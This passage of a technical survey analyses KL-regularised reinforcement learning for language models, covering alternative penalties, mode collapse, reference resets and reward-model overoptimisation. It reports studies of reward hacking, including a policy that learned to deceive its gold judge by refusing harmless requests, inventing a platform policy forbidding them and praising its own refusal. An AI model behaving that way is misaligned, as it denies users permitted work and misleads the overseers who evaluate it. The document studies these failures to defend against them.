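The two constants add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only −log π affects which policy is best. Its average under π is the entropy. The solution is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference policy.

Xiao and colleagues present the lack of a tuning parameter as an advantage, but this depends on the reward model having the right scale. In their experiments, they divide the scores by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and tune the divisor.

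### Why the entropy bonus needs a correction

The entropy bonus produced unreadable text when applied directly. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token of its text. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 2,344 after training with the entropy bonus and about 7 after training with the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

The target explains the failure, because nearly all of the 10^470 or so possible responses of 100 tokens are nonsense. Even if the reward model scored every nonsensical response 100 points below every sensible one, the weight of each nonsensical response would fall by a factor of only 10^43, and nonsense would still have nearly all the probability. The reference policy normally rules such text out.

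The correction restores the ordinary KL term, with β = 1, for responses whose reference probability is below α, and keeps the entropy term for the rest. In the three-response example with α = 0.2, the target is (0.224, 0.610, 0.166). A and B now have exactly the odds that labellers' preferences imply. But C, the best response, gets less than half the probability it has under the ordinary KL penalty, because it is the only response that the formula still multiplies by its reference probability, which is low.

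Xiao and colleagues tested this with PPO on a public dataset of 112,000 dialogue comparisons. To measure the mismatch, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's preference. The table gives the two settings behind their headline figures, improvements of 29% and 41%, and one weaker result:

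| Model and score divisor | Penalty | Mismatch | Tokens per response | Perplexity | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | Corrected, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | KL | 1.53 | 131 | 5.48 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | Corrected, α = 0.1 | 1.33 | 256 | 6.17 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
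| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | Corrected, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell in every row, but so did the entropy, which the method was supposed to raise. Responses became about twice as long, levelling off near 256 tokens, which suggests that many hit a limit. Responses of similar length tend to have more similar probabilities, so part of the improvement may come from length alone.

The thresholds don't quite fit the theory either. The proof concerns whole responses, but a threshold as high as 0.1 only makes sense for single tokens, because hardly any response of 100 tokens has a probability above that.

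A more basic problem is that the relative probability of two long texts doesn't show which opinion a model favours, because each opinion can be worded in many ways. A model could recommend tea and coffee equally often and still give one paragraph recommending tea a billion times the probability of one recommending coffee. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference's relative probability for a random pair of responses is usually close to 0 or 1, and offer this as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice, but their pairs are particular texts rather than opinions. The argument against KL is sound for short answers, such as a choice between options. For long text, one would have to group the responses by what they recommend before comparing probabilities.

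### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Xiao and colleagues want the reference to have less influence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, want a penalty that holds the policy more firmly to it. They argue that KL is too weak to protect against an inaccurate reward model, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · (E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1)

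The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself, so they differ greatly for responses whose probability rises a lot. For one response to become 1,000 times as likely while another's probability stays the same, the first must outscore the second by 6.9β under KL and by 999β under chi-squared. At β = 1, a reward model that overrates a response by 10 points can raise its probability about 22,000-fold under KL, but only about 11-fold under chi-squared if the response would otherwise have kept its reference probability.

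Chi-squared is a weaker penalty than KL on responses that lose probability. The chi-squared target's multiplier falls linearly with the score and can reach zero. In the example at β = 0.1, the chi-squared target puts all its probability on C, whereas the KL target leaves a tiny probability on A and B. Huang and colleagues therefore use both penalties, KL to keep every response possible and chi-squared to limit the large ratios. This combination gives the last row of the first table.

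This mixture also makes the method easy to implement. The algorithm, χPO, is DPO with the log-ratio replaced by the ratio plus the log-ratio. It clips the resulting gap between two responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max, where R_max is the highest possible reward, because ratios for whole responses can be extremely large.

Chi-squared is chosen because it measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If the reward model's average squared error is ε on responses from the reference, its average absolute error on responses from π is at most √(C · ε), where C = E_π[π/π_ref] is π's coverage coefficient. In the example, the coefficient is 1.78 for the KL target at β = 1 and 10 for the policy that always gives answer C. Penalising the coefficient therefore discourages a policy from relying on scores that the data can't support.

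Under the guarantee, the number of labelled pairs the method needs to nearly match any comparison policy's true reward depends on that policy's own C. For the KL methods that Huang and colleagues discuss, the number depends on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent, so one badly covered policy can make it very large. They also show that adding a forward KL term to DPO, as Fisch and colleagues did, doesn't provide the stronger guarantee unless the set of possible policies meets a convexity condition, which language models don't satisfy.

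The result assumes that the dataset is fixed, that both responses in each pair come from the reference, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, for example because they are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), a guarantee of this kind is impossible in general, and Huang and colleagues give a weaker one instead.

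The size of C is a harder limit in practice. C is always at least e^KL, so a policy 10 nats from its reference, the distance Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, has a C of 22,000 or more. The theory then requires very large datasets, and a chi-squared penalty with an ordinary β would prevent the policy from moving that far. The guarantee is therefore most informative for policies that stay close to the reference.

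### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, the cause is often the target. This behaviour is usually attributed to the training, and often to the direction of the KL divergence, because reverse KL is said to seek a single mode. But GX-Chen and colleagues find that in two common settings, a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions of KL tend to define a target concentrated in one place.

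Both cases follow from the ratio formula. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and score 2.0 and 2.1, a difference too small for most people to notice, then at β = 0.01 the reverse KL target makes the higher-scoring one 22,000 times as likely as the other.

If two responses have the same reward, their relative odds under the target are the same as under the reference, whatever β is. The log-probabilities of two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can easily differ by 20 nats under the reference, which makes one about 485 million times as likely as the other under the target. A forward KL penalty doesn't change this, because its target also multiplies the reference probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor.

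Dymetman's analysis of pass/fail rewards implies that when correct answers receive equal rewards, the target is only as narrow as the reference's distribution over them. The weak-penalty case is more serious because the target can then be far narrower than the reference.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the target gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. But that probability can be tiny. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, A's probability is about 1 in 81 million, and samples from the policy would show little variety.

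GX-Chen and colleagues propose a modification to the reward, called MARA, that defines a target with several peaks. Under the formula for the target, the rarer of two good responses needs a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities to become as likely as the other. Suppose B and C are both correct and score 1, A scores 0, and β is 0.5. The ordinary target for A, B and C is (0.169, 0.623, 0.208). Adding 0.5 · log 3 ≈ 0.55 to C's score gives (0.119, 0.440, 0.440), so the two correct answers become equally likely. Such a bonus cancels the reference's influence among responses that count as good, so it also raises the probability of rare responses that a faulty reward model wrongly scores as good.

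*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and blames the expected reward itself. On this view, the KL penalty only resists a pressure to collapse that the reward term creates, and works only with careful tuning. The paper divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability p of producing that outcome, so the objective becomes

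E[r/p] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

As written, the first term is the sum of all the outcomes' rewards, which no policy can change. It affects training only if the program treats 1/p as a constant when it differentiates. When β is zero, the updates then lead to probabilities proportional to the rewards, giving (0, 1/3, 2/3) in the example. This target requires non-negative rewards, and adding a constant to every reward changes it but not the exponential target. Working with outcomes, such as final answers, does avoid treating every wording as a separate option.

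Lost variety shows up in practice when a model has several attempts at a problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning with checkable answers often improves accuracy on one attempt while lowering the chance of at least one success in k attempts. They argue that researchers have neglected the choice of divergence as a remedy. Judging by the first table, this choice could matter where scores differ, but among answers with equal scores, every penalty in the table that refers to π_ref keeps the odds that π_ref gives them.

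### Matching the reward distribution

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, also reject reward maximisation and propose matching a distribution defined by the rewards. Their ideal target is exp(r/β)/Z, the same target an entropy bonus gives. The version they train adds the reference policy back, so its target is the familiar π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z.

Penalised reinforcement learning already approaches this target, so what distinguishes FlowRL is mainly how it gets there. A small network estimates log Z for each prompt, and training minimises

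(log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − r(x, y)/β − log π_ref(y|x))²

The square is zero for every response only when the policy matches the target. AGRO's loss is closely related, but it uses a batch average where FlowRL uses a learned log Z.

To make the method work on long solutions, the program also standardises the scores within each group of eight responses and divides both log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Without this division, the gradients explode on responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

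Dividing the log-ratio by the response's length greatly changes the target. Zhu and colleagues set 1/β to 15, so β is about 0.067. Zero loss then requires a log-ratio of |y| · (15r − log Z), where |y| is the number of tokens and r is the standardised score. For a 1,000-token response, this is like using a β of 0.000067. If half of a group's answers are correct, the correct answers have a standardised score of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so their log-ratios per token would have to differ by 30 nats.

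No real training run could reach the theoretical target, which is almost exactly the reference restricted to correct answers, with the probabilities of longer correct answers raised by larger factors. If a correct answer of 1,000 tokens becomes twice as likely, one of 2,000 tokens becomes four times as likely.

FlowRL's target has the weakness that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, but the method still performed well. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, it improved average results on six mathematics benchmarks by 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, and it also beat both on three coding benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report that its solutions were substantially more diverse. Since the target doesn't favour variety among correct answers, the gains probably come from the squared loss, the scaling or the point at which training stopped. Comparing FlowRL with a penalised policy gradient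 aimed at the same target would help to test this explanation.

### Using several references

A penalty can refer to more than one model. If β₁ and β₂ are the penalty strengths for two references, π₁ and π₂, the target is proportional to

π₁^(β₁/β) · π₂^(β₂/β) · exp(r/β), where β = β₁ + β₂

The two references combine as a weighted geometric mean. In the example, if the second reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.129, 0.393 and 0.478.

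Combining reference models with a geometric mean allows any one of them to nearly rule out a response. If one model gives a response a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it one in a million, their geometric mean is about 0.0003, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give a reference probability of 0.05. The geometric mean therefore suits a developer who wants only text that is plausible under both models, while averaging is better for keeping what either model can do.

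The two references can also be the initial policy and the current one. The penalty for moving away from the current policy, of strength β₁, limits how far the policy moves in each round, and the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, of strength β₀, limits the total distance. If every round reaches its target, the policy converges to π_initial · exp(r/β₀)/Z, so β₁ affects only the pace. With both strengths at 0.5 in the example, C's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.343, 0.508 and 0.587 over three rounds and settles at 0.660. If the only penalty is for moving away from the current policy, C's probability keeps rising towards 1, as it does over repeated rounds of TPO.

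### Resetting the reference

If each stage of training reaches its target, resetting the reference to the current policy gives the same final target as lowering β. Why not just lower β?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that the route a policy takes during training matters. They define a model's response coverage as the average number of samples it needs to produce one optimal response, so lower is better. In the three-response example, where C is the best response, the reference has a coverage of 10. Policy gradients can greatly increase this number even as the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

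A policy-gradient update can make the best response less likely when a good response is far more common. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, and they score 0, 0.9 and 1. One full policy-gradient update raises the expected reward from 0.825 to 0.835, but C's probability falls from 0.150 to 0.148. Nearly all the gain comes from moving probability from A to B. A KL penalty makes no difference to this first update.

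The loss is slight in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a case where it is extreme. The starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, yet during training the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many updates. Both effects grow with 1/√ε, where ε is how close to the maximum reward the policy must get. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes this. Best-of-N would solve the same problem with a few samples.

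A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, whatever its strength. To let the policy get within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty coefficient β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the policy has already collapsed.

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round. The penalty keeps each target close to the current policy, so it is easy to reach, and the improvements add up over the rounds. If every round reaches its target, the optimal responses become more likely each round, and the expected reward after t rounds is within β · log(C_base)/t of the maximum, where C_base is the starting model's response coverage.

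The theorem allows each round to miss its target only slightly. For ten rounds and a C_base of 10, the KL divergence from each target must stay below about 0.000005 nats. Practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, and Huang and colleagues point out that, under their theory, each round should be solved more thoroughly. The theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so rougher training could still work.

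Their complete guarantees, which also count gradient steps and samples, apply only to models that learn weights on top of fixed features. For these models, the number of steps grows with 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. They don't train a language model, but they demonstrate the difference with exact gradients on a small problem similar to the one in the proof. In that demonstration, resetting every 100 steps avoids a long plateau.

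The theory also covers the regression methods, including a version of REBEL in which both responses come from the current policy. It covers the squared loss behind the Kimi models too, which replaces β · log Z in the exact formula with the average score. In the original example at β = 1, this changes 0.768 to 0.5, so no set of probabilities that adds up to one can fit all three scores. The policy that minimises the loss is closer to the current policy than π* is. A stronger penalty shrinks this error, because the average score and β · log Z are nearly equal when β is large.

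Evidence from language models is less direct. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference came to dominate the loss and slowed learning until the researchers reset the reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that its algorithm scored up to six percentage points higher on AIME problems than DAPO, another reinforcement learning method. The algorithm updates the reference repeatedly, but it also corrects the KL gradient and limits the importance weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reference.

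Resetting the reference lets the policy drift away from the original model unless a second penalty prevents it. The only harm from this drift is a loss of variety if the reward is perfect, but with a learned reward model, resetting also removes a safeguard against reward hacking. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that resets lead to flatter regions where the reward is more accurate.

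### Sharpening without a reward

A developer can also change the reference by raising its probabilities to a power α above 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1. This makes likely responses even more likely and doesn't require a reward model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* treats the sharpened distribution as a separate target, which makes it possible to ask what a task reward adds beyond sharpening.

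The formula shows that sharpening can't change the order of any two responses by probability. It therefore helps when the base model already gives higher probability to good responses than to bad ones, and does harm otherwise. In the example, α = 2 turns the reference into (0.783, 0.196, 0.022), so the worst response becomes more likely and the best one nearly five times less likely. If the reference had given C a probability of 0.6 and A 0.1, the same operation would have raised C to 0.783.

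A task reward can make C more likely than A. This happens when exp(2/β) exceeds the reference's odds of 6 to 1 against C, which requires β below 1.12. Sharpening the reference first with α = 2 raises those odds to 36 to 1, so β has to be below 0.56.

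## What happens to the target when the reward model is wrong

Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, r = r_true + e. The target policy is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp(e(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An error of e in the reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(e/β). Overrating a response by one point multiplies its weight by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Underrating it by one point divides its weight by the same factor. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the target, because it cancels in Z.

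### A rare mistake

Suppose bad responses have a total probability of 0.001 under the reference, and the reward model overrates them, so that they score 1 point more than all other responses. Their share of the target is 0.001 · exp(1/β) divided by the sum of that number and 0.999:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Bad responses' share of the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
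| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

The share passes one half when β falls to 0.145. If the bad responses were a thousand times rarer, it would pass one half at β = 0.072. Rarity gives little protection because the share grows only in proportion to the bad responses' probability, but exponentially with 1/β.

Limiting the KL divergence wouldn't rule out this failure either. A policy that produces only these bad responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

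Ordinary tests of the reward model would probably miss the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* analyses a similar case, in which the bad responses should score 1 point less than the others. The reward model's error on these responses is then 2 points, but its mean squared error over the reference's responses is only 0.004. A sample of 100 responses from the reference contains no bad ones 90% of the time.

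### How much true reward is lost

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected true reward lost by training on imperfect scores. They take their covariance formula for the gain from training, apply it once with the true reward and once with the imperfect score, and subtract:

Loss = Cov_π_ref(r_true, w · (1 − exp(e/β)/E_true[exp(e/β)]))

Here w = exp(r_true/β)/Z_true is a response's probability under the correct target divided by its reference probability, and E_true is an average over the correct target. The bracket is negative for responses with an above-average error factor, which gain too much probability, and positive for the rest.

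In the three-response example, suppose C is actually worthless. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model still scores them 0, 1 and 2:

| β | Average score | True reward | True reward with perfect scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.379 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 1.587 | 0.268 | 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 0.0001 | 1.000 |

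As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks near β = 1.1. Below β = 0.56, the target has a lower true reward than the reference. This is overoptimisation, and it occurs here even if training reaches its target perfectly.

In this example, the loss grows as the penalty weakens, which is what Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude, but this is not true in general. Suppose instead that C's correct score is 2 and the only error is that B scores 1.5 instead of 1. The loss is then 0.01 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. C still has the highest score, so a very weak penalty leads to the right answer despite the error. A weak penalty is dangerous when the error is large enough to change which response scores highest.

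### What the penalty does guarantee

For rewards with fixed limits, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most

C_β · SD(r_true) · √E_π_ref[e²]

where SD is the standard deviation under the reference and C_β is a constant for a given β and range of rewards. If the reward model's errors on the reference's own responses shrink towards zero, so does the damage.

This guarantee is the strongest theoretical argument for the penalty. Developers can sample the reference's responses and use an average over them to bound what happens under a policy they haven't trained yet. No such bound is possible without the penalty, because a single overrated response can then receive all the probability, however rarely the reference produces it.

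The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls, because the constant contains a factor of 1/β and another that depends on how large the weights exp(r/β)/Z can become. In the rare-mistake case, with bad responses worth −1 and the others worth 0, the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.063. With this same reward model, the loss is about 0.007 at β = 0.5 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

It may also be hard to keep the reward model's errors small, because when every recorded judgment of a pair agrees, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also collecting data on how strong each preference is.

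### Errors with heavy tails

The bound assumes limited rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen without that assumption when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, but their true reward is no higher than the reference's.

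If the reward model's errors follow a power law, a policy can raise its score greatly while staying close to the reference. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 10,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference. A policy can put 1% of its probability on responses with those errors and keep the others in their original proportions. The errors then add at least 100 points to its average score, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.22 nats. If it instead puts 0.1% of its probability on responses with errors above a million, they add at least 1,000 points and the divergence is 0.03 nats. True reward hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the responses still follow the reference.

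Suppose the reward model's errors give its scores a heavier-than-exponential upper tail under the reference policy. A policy can then raise its expected reward without limit by moving a little probability onto responses with extremely high scores, while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. No value of β prevents this. The normaliser Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the target no longer defines a policy. A chi-squared penalty would penalise this shift in probability heavily.

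The KL penalty can work when the errors have lighter tails. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), putting 1% of the probability on errors above 10,000 adds about 100 nats to the KL divergence for the same 100 points, so the penalty outweighs the gain when β is above 1. If the errors are also independent of the true reward under the reference, the average of exp(e/β) is the same at every level of true reward. The target then has the same mix of good and bad responses, and so the same expected true reward, as it would with perfect scores. Kwa and his co-authors show that, in this case, weakening the penalty raises the true reward.

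In tests, the scores of language reward models were consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of reward hacking in language models. The rare-mistake case requires only that the overrated responses are bad, which violates the assumption of independence. It can occur without heavy tails or a very large error.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparison labels, trained policies against those proxies, and then scored the policies with the gold model.

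The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score was approximately d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depended on the proxy, and larger proxies did better. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

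In the experiments, a KL penalty didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given divergence from the starting model. It acted much like stopping early. This can still help, since a policy that stops near the peak gold score is better than one that goes past it. But the result suggests that the penalty controls how far the policy moves from the starting model without steering it towards better responses.

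### Language models as judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with language models as judges. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used these smaller judges to train three policies of four to eight billion parameters with GRPO.

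All the judges that scored without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the penalty would help by training Llama-3.1-8B against the largest judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Hacking was similar in all five runs.

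This is direct evidence against relying on the penalty at these settings, but even the largest weight was weak compared with the scores. GRPO divides scores by their spread within each group. If that spread is 1 point, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.1, at which a one-point error changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Errors on a ten-point scale can be much larger than one point. A stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, along with much of the improvement. The test also used only one judge and one starting policy.

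The same experiments show how little a judge's average accuracy reveals. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's written criteria | 89.7 | Collapsed |
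| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The second and fourth judges agree with the gold judge about equally often, but only one of them produced policies with high gold scores. One would expect this if the damage comes from rare responses that a fixed test set hardly contains.

The policies in the last row weren't good either. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama policy trained against a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. It refused harmless requests, invented a platform policy that forbade them, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted this even after the researchers wrote instructions against it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy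 beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

Experiments with a gold model can understate overoptimisation, because a rising gold score is evidence of a rising true reward only while the gold model remains reliable.

### Penalising steep gradients instead

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with a different one. The idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the response or the model loses most of the score. Training should therefore prefer policies on broad plateaus. The method maximises

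E[r] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected score with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's own gradient, the program moves the parameters slightly along ∇J, computes the gradient again and divides the difference by the size of the move. It reuses the same sampled responses, so the extra cost is small. In one set of runs, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

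The theoretical argument is that penalising the gradient favours flat maxima in parameter space, where two very similar responses are unlikely to get very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, such large differences must be errors. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The argument therefore gives a reason to try the method on language models but doesn't prove that it works for them.

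The most informative experiment trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5 for correctness. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B |
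| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

When the judge supplied the reward, the unregularised 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Models without regularisation got undeserved reward from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, so it can protect against a faulty reward, but the gradient penalty worked even better. When the rule supplied the reward, there was less to exploit, and the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same.

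The results were similar for general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the models' answers with reference answers. A three-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without regularisation, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty.

Tuning may explain why the KL penalty helped here but not in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. For the instruction tests, the researchers searched for the best penalty strength and chose the stopping point by the win rate during training. Liu and colleagues ran their policies for up to 1,200 steps. If the penalty mainly delays hacking, it will look useful only in runs that stop early enough. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different judges and tasks.

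The gradient penalty can also fail when a reward model overrates a broad class of responses, such as long ones, because the error could form a plateau instead of a peak. The paper acknowledges that its method could then encourage hacking and that the gradient could be a misleading warning sign. The problem didn't appear in its experiments, but they used models of at most three billion parameters.

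### When the penalty preserves hacking

The KL penalty can also keep a policy from unlearning mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. The model had 101,706 parameters and solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

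At the target, equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds, so the "hack fraction", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, should stay at its starting value, which averaged 0.128. But in training without a penalty, it fell to 0.025 when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, it ended at 0.160, though results varied widely between runs. With this shared wrong answer, the increase was much clearer at a higher learning rate, where the hack fraction rose by 0.600.

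How widely the checker accepts a mistake matters because all the problems share the same parameters. Suppose the checker accepts "37" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Each rejection makes "37" less likely, and some of that change carries over to the problem where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts "37" everywhere, each acceptance also makes "37" more likely on the other problems. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, how widely the checker accepted a mistake no longer had an effect.

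A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the target, where the hack fraction is unchanged. When each mistake was limited to one problem, training with a lower β had the useful side effect of reducing the hack fraction by 0.104. Raising β to 0.3 removed this effect (the change was 0.000) and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

Some of that lost accuracy must come from the penalty itself. At β = 0.3, the target multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by 28. If the model starts with a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the checker accepts no wrong answers to it, the target has only a 22% chance of solving it. The starting model almost never solved some problems, so a penalty this strong would have kept accuracy down even with a perfect checker.

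The study is also very small, and the researchers planted the mistakes themselves. The direction of the effect depends on the learning rate, because large steps amplified the one-problem mistakes too. The study is mainly useful as a counterexample to the idea that staying near the reference always helps. It helps only if the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. The same logic suggests the penalty should help against a mistake that the checker accepts on every problem.

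### Averaging several reward models

Another approach is to reduce the reward model's errors before training, since the target magnifies them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models brings the expected true reward closer to the value that perfect scores would give, with the gap shrinking as n^(−1/2). The theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the models are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that their errors average to zero for every response.

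Suppose each reward model's error on a response has a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, overrating the response by one standard deviation multiplies its weight by about 22,000. Averaging 16 independent reward models reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, and the factor falls to about 12.

If all 16 models overrate the response by 1 point, however, their average does too, and the factor is still 22,000. Shared errors are likely because the models often learn from the same comparisons and start from similar networks. If labellers preferred confident wrong answers, every model trained on their choices would tend to prefer them too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

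Experiments support this reading. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) reports that some exploits survived because all the models in an ensemble made similar mistakes. Averaging is therefore a sensible defence against random differences between training runs, but it can't correct errors that come from the data. The worst-case form of distillation uses disagreement between reward models differently, but it too needs at least one model without the error.

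### The supervised loss as a guard

A penalty can also make the policy cautious where the preference data leave the reward uncertain. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contest between a policy, which maximises its penalised reward, and an adversary, which chooses the reward model. The adversary's reward model must fit the human preferences well, but otherwise it gives the policy as little reward as possible relative to a baseline distribution of responses.

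This contest reduces to an ordinary training loss. For a given reward, the best policy's penalised objective is worth β · log Z. The adversary wants to minimise this value minus the baseline's average reward, plus the loss for misfitting the preferences. Writing the reward in terms of its own optimal policy π, as in DPO, makes β · log Z cancel and leaves

DPO loss − c · E_baseline[log π(y|x)]

plus a constant, where c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the usual supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Adding supervised training to DPO is thus equivalent to guarding against the least favourable reward that still fits the data, provided the order of the policy's and the adversary's choices doesn't matter.

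Regularized Preference Optimization did better than DPO in its developers' experiments. They also prove that it needs only partial coverage, so the data don't have to cover every policy the model could represent.

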